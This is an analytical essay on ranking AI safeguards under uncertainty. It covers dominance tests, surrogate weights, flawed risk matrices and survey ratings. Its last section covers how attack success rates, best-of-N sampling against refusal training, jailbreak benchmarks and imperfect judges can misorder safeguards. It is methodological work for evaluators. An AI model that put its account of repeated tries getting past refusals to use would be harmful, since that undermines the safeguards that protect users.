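The company needs only a ranking of the harms, but a ranking of the shares removed is not enough. In both versions, A does better than B in the worst scenario and worse in the other two. The only difference is whether A removes 20% or 10% of the risk in the third scenario, and that decides whether A dominates. The shares must therefore be cardinal, measured on an interval scale with the same unit in every scenario, because the test adds up differences between them. Multiplying all the shares by the same positive number would not change the result, nor would adding the same amount to A's and B's shares in one scenario.

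A threat score that is only monotonic cannot supply such shares. If a safeguard lowers a scenario's score from 10 to 5, the score falls by half. Squaring every score keeps the same order, but the score then falls from 100 to 25, or by three quarters. This limits the claim in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* that a monotonic metric is reliable for assessing safety measures. Such a metric could correctly rank the scenarios, and two safeguards within one scenario. To compare safeguards across several scenarios, an evaluator would also need cardinal evidence of how much risk each safeguard removes.

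Evaluators can often estimate the share of risk a safeguard removes without knowing the absolute risk. If a safeguard halves the number of attempts and lowers each attempt's chance of success by 40%, it leaves 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the risk, and so removes 70% whether there are a hundred attackers or a hundred thousand. Evaluators still have to establish the 50% and the 40%, but they can often study these by testing the safeguard, without waiting for a catastrophe.

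Errors in the shares add up as the test moves down the list. If every share may be wrong by up to five percentage points, A's lead in one scenario may be wrong by ten, and its total lead across three scenarios by 30. Version 1 leads by 40 points after one scenario, 20 after two and zero after three, so errors of this size could undo its dominance. A cautious evaluator would repeat the test with the lowest plausible shares for A and the highest for B. If A still passes, errors of that size would not change the choice.

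### How often one safeguard dominates

A simple model gives an idea of how often the order of the harms will settle a choice. Suppose that the shares both safeguards remove in each scenario are independent draws from the same continuous probability distribution. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that one of the safeguards dominates the other is then

2 × (2*n* choose *n*) / 4ⁿ

for *n* scenarios, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is 62.5% for three scenarios and about 35% for ten. The chance of simple dominance falls much faster, from 25% for three scenarios to 0.2% for ten, so knowing the order of the harms becomes more valuable as the list grows. Real safeguards won't follow this model exactly. If a good safeguard tends to be good in every scenario, for example, dominance will be more common.

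Data from other fields give similar figures. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek examined 51 datasets on subjects from medicine to sport, each with between 3 and 21 attributes. On average, simple dominance settled 25% of the comparisons between pairs of objects and cumulative dominance settled 58%, with a range of 11% to 94% across datasets. These figures don't show how often one AI safeguard dominates another. Şimşek also warns that cumulative dominance is sensitive to the attributes' units. This would be a problem if each scenario were scored in points on a different test, but shares of risk avoid it because a share of 0.4 means 40% of the risk in every scenario.

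When there are more than two candidates, one is less likely to dominate all the others. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* (Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia, 2014) found that when attributes are continuous, as shares of risk are, such an option is common in only a minority of choice problems. A company could still shorten the list by discarding every candidate that another dominates. Kirkwood and Sarin's algorithm similarly uses pairwise comparisons to partially order all the options.

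Baucells and colleagues used the result to explain the success of a simple rule that resembles "worst first". For safeguards, the rule is to choose the one that removes the largest share of the worst risk, and to look at the second scenario only to break a tie. If one safeguard dominates all the others, the rule will choose it or another that is equally good. In Şimşek's numeric datasets, a decision based on the first attribute that differed matched the full weighted calculation for 83% of pairs on average. When no safeguard dominates, the rule may choose a worse one. In the filter example, it would choose the message filter, which prevents less than a third as much harm as the invoice filter.

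### Filling in the harms with centroid weights

If neither safeguard dominates, the company can still choose between them by replacing the unknown harms with typical values that respect the order. One option is to use *rank-order centroid weights*, which are the average of all the sets of weights that are in the right order and add up to one, with every set counting equally. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) attributes these weights to a 1992 paper by Barron.

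For three scenarios, these sets form a triangle. At its corners, the worst scenario accounts for all the harm (1, 0, 0), the worst two share it equally (½, ½, 0), or all three share it equally (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Apart from scale, these are the same cases that decide whether one safeguard dominates another. The centre of a triangle is the average of its corners, so the weights are

*w₁* = (1 + ½ + ⅓) / 3 = 0.611

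*w₂* = (½ + ⅓) / 3 = 0.278

*w₃* = ⅓ / 3 = 0.111

In general, the weight of the scenario in position *i* out of *n* is

*wᵢ* = (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

With these weights, version 2 of A removes 0.6 × 0.611 + 0.3 × 0.278 + 0.1 × 0.111 = 0.461 of the total harm and B removes 0.306, so the company should choose A.

Even someone who doubts the weights has good reasons to choose A here. If all the harm is in the worst scenario, A removes 60% of it and B removes 20%. If the worst two scenarios share the harm equally, A removes 45% and B removes 35%, and if all three do, A removes 33.3% and B removes 36.7%. A's reduction in total harm is therefore never more than 3.3 percentage points below B's, while B's can be 40 points below A's. A narrowly fails to dominate B, because B is better in about 2% of the triangle, where the three harms are almost equal.

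The evidence on centroid weights in other fields is mixed. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three formulae for turning a ranking into weights and found centroid weights the most accurate at identifying the best option. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight methods against a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions. Centroid weights did relatively poorly there, although they do well in simulations. One of the most successful methods made each weight 0.716 times the one before it. For three criteria, this gives weights of 0.449, 0.321 and 0.230, which are considerably more even than the centroid weights.

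The opposite objection is that centroid weights are far too even for catastrophic risks. With three scenarios, the weights imply that the worst is only 5.5 times as harmful as the least harmful, but people who think about catastrophic risks often expect differences of several orders of magnitude. In Kim and Potluri's casualty table, the average for sarin is about 4,200 times the average for ricin. If the harms in the three scenarios equaled the table's averages for sarin, anthrax and ricin, the worst would account for 98% of the total, not the 61% that centroid weights assign it.

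This difference can change the decision. For two scenarios, the centroid weights are 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of three. Under these weights the invoice filter is better, removing 15% of the total harm against 7.5% for the message filter. If the two harms were instead as uneven as Kim and Potluri's scores for sarin and anthrax, 18.94 and 0.58, the message filter would remove 9.7% of the total and the invoice filter only 1.8%. But it would not be safe to assume steeper weights, because with the annotators' estimates of success the ratio between the same two threats is only 1.4, which favours the invoice filter again.

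Another problem with treating all sets of weights as equally likely is that the result depends on how one scales the harms before averaging. Centroid weights come from fixing the total harm at 1. One could equally fix the worst harm at 1 and average over all values of the other two that respect the order. The average harms are then 1, ⅔ and ⅓, which correspond to weights of 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. Suppose safeguard C removes shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and safeguard D removes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Centroid weights favour C, by 0.394 to 0.367, while the new weights favour D, by 0.383 to 0.367, so the ranking reverses without any new information about the harms. Punkka shows that many rules for choosing with incomplete information have a similar weakness. Dominance doesn't have it, because rescaling the harms cannot change which safeguard removes more.

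### Asking for one ratio

The company could instead ask experts for slightly more than a ranking. Suppose they are confident that the worst scenario does at least *r* times as much harm as the second. The company can then run the same dominance test after multiplying both safeguards' shares in the worst scenario by *r*. This works because dividing that scenario's harm by *r* offsets the multiplication, and *x₁*/*r* is still at least as large as *x₂*, so the harms stay in order.

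For version 2 of A and a ratio of 1.25, the running totals become 0.75, 1.05 and 1.15 for A, and 0.25, 0.75 and 1.15 for B, so A is now never behind. If the worst scenario does at least 25% more harm than the second, A is at least as good as B, whatever the harm in the third. The company could also ask whether the worst scenario does at least 1.5 times as much harm as the least harmful one, which would be enough wherever the middle one falls between them. Experts may be able to answer such a question even if they can't estimate either harm within a factor of ten, especially if the main uncertainty, such as the number of attackers, affects both scenarios equally.

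For the filters, the experts would have to say whether the messages do more or less than six times as much harm as the invoices. If their estimates of the ratio run from 10 to 100, the experts disagree widely but all favour the message filter. If the estimates run from 2 to 20, the choice depends on who is right, and the company knows it needs to investigate that ratio. Centroid weights would give the same answer in both cases, so the company would not see the disagreement.

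Some research supports asking for ratios. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated decisions based on imperfect judgements and found that, at some levels of error, judged ratios led to better decisions than judged orders. But the simulated judgements had only random errors, and experts on catastrophic risk may share a bias. Danielson also concludes that information about the strength of preferences can significantly improve the weights if analysts use it carefully. Others object, as Punkka reports, that asking for numbers makes judgements less reliable. Asking only for a lower bound on the ratio limits this danger, since the experts can set it well below their best guess. If a bound of 2 settles the choice, they don't need to estimate whether the true ratio is 5 or 500.

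"Worst first" is a sound rule for choosing between safeguards if the gaps between scenarios are large enough. Suppose each scenario does at least ten times as much harm as the next. All the scenarios after the worst then add up to less than a ninth of its harm, so a safeguard that removes 12 percentage points more of the worst risk than its rival is better, even if it reduces none of the other risks and the rival eliminates them all. To rely on this, the company must know that every gap is at least tenfold, but ordinal scores show only the order of the scenarios.

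## How rating scales and risk matrices misorder risks

The dominance test requires the scenarios to be in the right order. Organisations often order them by rating each one on a few short scales and combining the ratings, but the resulting order can be wrong even when every rating is correct.

### A misordered pair

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. An assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's number or colour gives the risk's priority. Suppose the company with the chat assistant uses the grid below, where each cell's number is the product of a likelihood rating and an impact rating, both from 1 to 5.

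| Chance in a year | Loss up to $200,000 | $200,000–400,000 | $400,000–600,000 | $600,000–800,000 | $800,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 40–60% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 20–40% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0–20% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

One scenario has a 41% chance of happening and would cost $410,000, so it scores 9. Another has a 39% chance and would cost $790,000, so it scores 8. The company would deal with the first scenario before the second, even though the expected loss is $168,100 for the first and $308,100 for the second. The assessor put both in the correct bands, but the scores don't reflect where a scenario falls within its bands. The first is just above the lower edge of both its bands, and the second is just below the upper edge of both.

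Adding the ratings would give both scenarios a 6. Adding and multiplying can also rank risks differently. Ratings of 1 and 5 score higher than ratings of 2 and 3 when added (6 against 5), but lower when multiplied (5 against 6). Talbot (2017), who defends matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?*, considers the two methods equivalent for setting priorities.

Krisper repeats an example based on the American military standard MIL-STD-882C. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency class. The first leak rates as medium risk because an ounce is negligible, while the second rates as high. Over a week, however, the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second loses ten.

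### Cox's results

The fuel example comes from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox analyzed risk matrices mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

A three-by-three grid shows why the fraction is so small. Both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal bands. The top right cell is red, the five cells along the left and bottom edges are green, and the other three are yellow. Every red risk is larger than every green one, because the smallest product of the two values is 0.44 in the red cell and the largest in a green cell is 0.33. A yellow risk can be larger or smaller than a red or green one, and two risks of the same colour can be in either order. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair contains one red and one green risk with probability 2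 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. For the other 88% of pairs, the colours don't determine which risk is larger.

Very different risks can also share a cell, a problem known as range compression. In the company's grid, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 19% chance of losing $190,000 both score 1, although the expected losses are $100 and $36,100.

This is a particular problem when judging safeguards. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, notes that organisations also use matrices to re-rate a risk to show that a control works. A safeguard that lowered the chance of the $790,000 loss from 39% to 21% would prevent $142,200 a year in expected losses but leave the score at 8. A different safeguard that lowered the chance from 41% to 39% would prevent only $15,800 a year but reduce the score from 12 to 8.

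Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Take a two-by-two grid with dividing lines at a 50% probability and a $500,000 loss, and suppose that the probability and the loss in millions of dollars always add up to 0.75. A 60% probability of losing $150,000 rates as medium, because the probability is high and the loss is low. A 40% probability of losing $350,000 rates as low, because both are low. But the expected losses are $90,000 and $140,000, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. It misorders every pair with different ratings, whereas random guessing would get half of them right on average, because all the low-rated risks have expected losses of at least $125,000 and all the medium-rated ones have less.

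Real risks seldom fit this pattern exactly, but frequency and severity may well be negatively correlated across AI scenarios, which range from common, less severe harms such as everyday fraud to rare, extreme ones such as engineered epidemics.

### How to build a better matrix

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains them for practitioners:

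- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and impact can't take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

These conditions leave very little choice in how to colour a matrix. If risk is likelihood times impact, the points of equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge has part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge. The curve for a small enough risk also passes through every cell in the left column and bottom row, so none of those can be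 red.

Under Cox's theorem, all cells in the left column and bottom row must be green, and no cell in the column or row next to these may be red. With three colours, these rules allow only one colouring of a three-by-three grid and one of a four-by-four grid. The military standard breaks the rules because it rates an improbable catastrophe as medium and a remote one, the next likelihood class up, as high. Such faults seem to be common. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* reports that most of the papers examined had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

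The valid colouring is awkward for catastrophic risks because every scenario in the lowest likelihood band must be green, however severe. If that band runs from 0 to 20%, a 15% chance of the worst outcome on the scale gets the same colour as a 1% chance of a trivial one.

Assessors can avoid much of this difficulty by using bands whose upper limit is ten times the lower one and adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them. Each rating then gives the likelihood or severity to within a factor of ten, and the sum gives the expected harm to within a factor of 100. Each extra point raises both ends of that range tenfold, so two scenarios whose sums differ by one point may still be in the wrong order, but a difference of two or more guarantees the right order if the ratings are correct. The guarantee fails for open-ended bands, such as "less than one in a million" or "more than a million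 deaths".

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but replies that a matrix should support decisions, not make them. He values a matrix for presenting many risks on one page and for the discussion it prompts, which he sometimes values more than the rating. In his hypothetical example, assessors first rate a minor injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then check the incident reports and find more than seven cases in ten years. The risk is still rated low, but Talbot points out that a plumber would cost very little, so the rating alone shouldn't decide whether to repair the pipe. He also expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if they define each risk and level precisely, and he doubts that it matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list.

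These are good reasons to hold the workshop, but they don't make the resulting order correct. Two teams that agree on every rating in the company's grid will both put the $168,100 risk above the $308,100 one. Talbot's further claim that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of pairs seems too strong, because the company's own estimates ordered the two scenarios correctly before the assessor converted them into ratings.

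### What an average rating hides

Assessors who are unsure which level applies may spread their probability over several levels and report the average. Suppose one risk is certain to be level 3 out of 5, and another has a 70% chance of being level 2 and a 30% chance of being level 5. The average ratings are 3.0 and 2.9, so the first risk looks slightly worse. But if the five levels stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 casualties, the expected casualties are 100 for the first risk and 3,007 for the second.

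The average treats every step on the scale as equally large. This result reverses even if each level is only twice as bad as the one before, rather than ten times as bad. With values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the certain risk has an expected harm of 4 and the uncertain one has an expected harm of 6.2.

To see when the order survives any relabelling, let *Pₖ* be the probability that the harm reaches level *k* or higher, and let *vₖ* be the amount of harm at level *k*. The expected harm is then

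*v₁* + *P₂*(*v₂* − *v₁*) + *P₃*(*v₃* − *v₂*) + *P₄*(*v₄* − *v₃*) + *P₅*(*v₅* − *v₄*)

The average rating is the special case in which *v₁* and every bracket equal 1. If one risk is at least as likely as another to reach *every* level, its expected harm is at least as high for any values that increase with the level. This relation is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. If each risk is more likely than the other to reach some level, either can have the higher expected harm, depending on the values. The argument is the same as for the running totals of safeguards' shares, with probabilities replacing shares and steps in harm replacing layers.

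In the example, the certain risk is more likely to reach at least level 3 (100% versus 30%), while the uncertain risk is more likely to reach levels 4 and 5 (30% versus zero). Neither risk dominates the other, so their averages of 3.0 and 2.9 don't establish which is worse.

### Averaged ratings in the MIT survey

Saeri and colleagues averaged severity ratings in this way in their survey of AI risks, which MIT publishes. Between September and November 2025, experts from 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk in their own fields. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual" and "pragmatic mitigations". In the second, organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed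 all three rounds, and between 34 and 163 rated any given risk.

The scale covers ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" extends up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm averages out to an expected severity of 2.55.

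The table shows the five risks with the highest averages under business as usual, and the probability of catastrophe within five years in both scenarios.

| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
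| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Three risks tie for first place, but the tie between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics depends on treating the steps between severity levels as equal. A risk's average score is 1 plus the sum of its probabilities of reaching each of levels 2 to 5, so two risks with the same average have the same sum. Dangerous capabilities are 4.9 percentage points more likely to reach the catastrophic level, so competitive dynamics must be ahead by about the same amount in total across the lower levels. Neither risk is more likely to reach every level, so which is worse depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than severe harm.

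Even after allowing for rounding, the same arithmetic rules out dominance in seven of the ten pairs among these five risks. This assumes that each risk's average and probability of catastrophe come from the same combined distribution of the experts' answers. Settling the other three pairs requires the full distributions, which MIT's *Severity Rankings* can display for each risk in both scenarios. For each pair, only the probabilities of reaching each of the four higher levels need to be compared.

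The steps on this scale are probably very unequal. If a catastrophe is so much worse than severe harm that it outweighs all the other levels, the risks rank by their probability of catastrophe, and competitive dynamics drop from joint first to fourth. The survey doesn't firmly establish this order either, because the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap, and partly different groups of experts rated the two.

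Even dominance would guarantee the order only if each level represented the same amount of harm for every risk. "Severe" could mean a few hundred deaths for one risk and several hundred thousand for another. Saeri and colleagues concede that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent across areas of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, which counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

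The comparison between the two scenarios has a similar problem. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which looks almost uniform. The probability of catastrophe fell less evenly, by more than half for competitive dynamics but by about 44% for dangerous capabilities. The median fall of 0.44 points could reflect very different improvements, such as 44% of the probability moving from minor to negligible harm, or 11% moving from catastrophic to negligible harm.

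The survey can't rank safeguards. The researchers deliberately described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. Larger falls for the worst risks might mean that those risks are easier to reduce, or only that they had further to fall.

### A hazard score from 1 to 64

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which twelve AI developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. NVIDIA's framework, one of the twelve, has a numerical score for comparing hazards.

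Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the score. Their reason for using it resembles the argument for Monte Carlo Expected Threat. Since people perceive risk differently, they expect little insight from the exact size of any one risk and consider relative levels across models and types of risk far more valuable. The formula is

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

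Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four attributes gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. Scores therefore range from 1 to 64. The 49 in the framework's template for a disinformation hazard is presumably a placeholder, because the formula can't produce a score between 48 and 64.

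The order of the scores depends on the values assigned to the levels. A permanent harm that develops gradually scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in the first bracket, and an intermittent harm with rapid onset scores 1 + 1 = 2. If the three levels had the values 1, 3 and 4 instead of 0.5, 1 and 2, the sums would be 5 and 6. With everything else equal, the two hazards would change places, even though each attribute's levels would still be in the same order. The order holds for any increasing positive values only when one hazard rates at least as high as the other on all five attributes.

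A more serious problem is that the "severity" part of the formula measures a hazard's duration and speed but not how many people it harms or how badly. Suppose a fault instantly deletes users' drafts and an AI-assisted epidemic develops gradually. Both have permanent effects and a low probability, and both are hard to detect and strike at random. The lost drafts score 2 × 4 × 3, or 24, but the epidemic scores only 2 × 2.5 × 3, or 15, because it is slower.

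NVIDIA's template also lowers a risk's score when the harm is easier to detect. For example, an invisible watermark on the model's output lowers the score for disinformation, but it would reduce the harm only if someone checked for the watermark and acted in time. Krisper objects to a similar factor in an older engineering method because being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe.

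The framework's preliminary assessment avoids the arithmetic problem. It rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings. Relabelling all three scales in the same way, with the levels kept in order, doesn't change which model has the higher maximum. The steps between levels therefore don't need to be equal, but a 4 for autonomy must be comparable to a 4 for capabilities, which is still a judgement.

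### AI Harmonics and the spacing of ranks

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) also aims to rank harms without assuming equal steps. It uses 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording a type of harm and an affected group. It ranks nine groups in an illustrative order of severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. For each type of harm, it plots the groups' ranks against the cumulative share of annotations and takes the area under the curve as the score.

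With *M* groups, this area equals the average rank minus one half, divided by *M*. Political and economic harms had the largest area, 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Financial and business harms had the smallest, 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.1.

Vei and colleagues point out that the result wouldn't change if the general public had a severity of 10 instead of 9. This is true only because the method replaces severity values with equally spaced ranks from 1 to 9. Suppose one type of harm always affects vulnerable groups, at rank 7, and another affects the general public, at rank 9, 60% of the time and businesses, at rank 3, the other 40%. The average ranks are 7 and 6.6. If harm to the general public should count as 20, the averages become 7 and 13.2, and the order of the two harms reverses.

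Their robustness test doesn't address this, because it kept the spacing between groups the same. They randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the order of severity one, two or five times, and the resulting rankings of harms had correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. The ranking therefore changes little under small disagreements about the order of the groups, but larger changes to the order matter much more. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86.

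Comparing the curves directly is a better test. If one type of harm's curve lies above another's throughout, it has first-order stochastic dominance and stays ahead however the ranks are spaced. If the curves cross, the order depends on the spacing. Either way, the ranking would reflect who is harmed but not how badly, because an injury and a minor inconvenience to the same group count equally. The method also ignores the number of incidents, since it uses only each group's share.

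### Ordering first, numbers afterwards

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, also used to rely on a formula. In version 3, its publisher, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), assigned a number to each rating, and the formula combined the numbers. For example, a flaw that attackers could exploit over the internet received 0.85 for access, and one that required physical contact received 0.2.

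For version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST ranked combinations of ratings by severity before assigning scores. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups and asked experts to compare combinations that represented the groups. It used these comparisons to calculate a ranking of the groups from least to most severe. Experts then helped place the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical to match the earlier version. FIRST then assigned scores by fitting the groups in each class into that class's range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical flaws. Small adjustments distinguish the combinations within a group.

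When experts compare whole combinations of features, the order doesn't depend on arithmetic with arbitrary numbers. The experts can also account for two features being much more dangerous together than apart, which a fixed formula might miss.

The gaps between scores still don't measure differences in harm. There are 11 possible scores for critical flaws and 39 for low ones, so the gap between two groups depends partly on how many other groups share their class. Averaging CVSS scores across a company's systems therefore has the same problem as averaging severity ratings. The order also depends on the experts' judgement, and FIRST warns that the base score, which describes only the flaw, measures severity, not risk.

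AI developers could use the same procedure for threats by asking experts to compare written scenarios in pairs. The experts would have to consider both likelihood and severity to compare the scenarios by baseline risk. These comparisons would give the developers the order that the dominance test requires.

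## When a test puts safeguards in the right order

To choose between safeguards, a developer needs to know what share of the risk each one removes, and usually estimates this by testing. Testers send harmful requests to the system with each safeguard in place in turn and compare the *attack success rates*. This rate is the share of harmful requests that the system complied with, according to a *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as harmful. If the company with the chat assistant measures a rate of 10% with refusal training and 20% with an output filter, refusal training seems to be the better safeguard, but it may not be, no matter how many requests the testers send.

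### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success rate observed in a test from the probability it should estimate, that an attack of a given kind succeeds. To define that probability, evaluators have to state which outputs count as harmful, which requests attackers make, and under what conditions, including how many tries attackers get.

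Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the underlying quantities to be the same kind of thing and relevant to the claim. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. The second, *measurement validity*, requires each observed rate to measure its underlying quantity accurately. A larger sample can't fix a failure of either condition, because it reduces only random error.

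### One try or many

Counting rules often break the first condition. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, researchers had reported success rates of 89% for a new method of attack and 31% for an established one. For the established method, they generated a single response to each request. For the new one, they generated 392 responses, and a scoring program chose the one to be judged. If a system complies with a request 1% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in 392 independent tries is

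1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The reported gap therefore doesn't show which method is more effective per try.

Many tries can make even unaltered requests appear as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open model, at a setting that makes its outputs very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% with a single try. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

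Giving both safeguards the same number of tries makes the comparison fair, but their order can still depend on that number, because repeated tries can get past a safeguard that fails at random. Suppose the company's filter always misses the same 20% of fraudulent requests, while refusal training fails at random on 10% of tries. With one try, refusal training looks better because it lets through 10% of the requests, compared with 20% for the filter. With three tries, it looks worse because it lets through 27%, while the filter still lets through 20%. If fraudsters can ask again, the company should choose the filter.

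*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind between attack methods tested against GPT-4.1-mini. The methods' success rates grow at different speeds as the number of tries increases, so their ranking after one try may not hold after many. The paper proposes collecting a limited number of tries for each request, estimating how the chance of success varies between requests, and extrapolating to more tries. With these estimates, the company could see that its two safeguards behave differently, which it couldn't tell from a single average.

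The way tries are arranged may also affect the ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight jailbreaks, techniques for getting a system to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On one model, a method that led another by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind after the researchers changed the number of responses and, for one of the methods, the number of separate searches. The result doesn't show which change mattered more.

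### What an imperfect judge does to the order

Judges make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that a judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests get a harmful answer. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 marks 270 of those answers and 35 of the other 700, so the observed rate is 30.5% instead of 30%. In general, when the testers judge one response per request,

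observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

which is the same as

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for the outputs under safeguards A and B, the first term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

observed rate A − observed rate B = (TPR − FPR) × (true rate A − true rate B)

As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, the observed difference has the same sign as the true one, so the test ranks the safeguards correctly. This holds even for a poor judge. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to three but keeps its sign, although sampling noise can hide it more easily.

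Under these conditions, the observed rate is the true rate on an interval scale with a different unit and zero point. Differences between observed rates can be compared, but ratios can't, and the share of risk that a safeguard removes is a ratio. For example, a safeguard that lowers the true rate from 50% to 10% removes 80% of the successes, but the rate observed with the first judge falls from 47.5% to 13.5%, a drop of only 72%. The size of this error depends on the rate before the safeguard, so it differs between scenarios and could change the result of a dominance test.

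Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to AI judges. The formula comes from epidemiology, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is when the diagnostic test makes errors. It divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so when the TPR is only slightly higher, small errors in the inputs can cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets worse, including in comparisons between models.

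### When the errors differ

The guarantee fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems that each comply with half of the harmful requests. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from either system, yet the expected attack success rates are 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The judge misses more harmful outputs from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, so the second looks less safe even though the judge is equally accurate on both.

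Unequal errors can also reverse a true difference. Suppose the true rate is 0.30 with safeguard A and 0.40 with safeguard B. The judge's FPR is 0.05 for both, but its TPR is 0.9 for outputs under A and 0.6 for outputs under B.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmful outputs marked | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.270 | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.240 |
| Harmless outputs marked | 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 |
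| Observed rate | 0.305 | 0.270 |

B appears safer, although the system complies with a third more requests under B than under A.

A condition that rules out such reversals comes from Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, a study of image generators. They define the bias as the observed rate minus the true rate:

bias = FPR × (1 − true rate) − (1 − TPR) × true rate

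The order is certain to be right if the true gap is larger than the difference between the two biases. In the table, the bias is +0.005 for A and −0.13 for B. The difference of 0.135 exceeds the true gap of 0.10, so the condition fails. If B's true rate were 0.50, its bias would be −0.175, and the difference between the biases would be 0.18. That is less than the true gap of 0.20, so the order would be right. But the observed rates would be 0.305 and 0.325, a gap of only 0.02.

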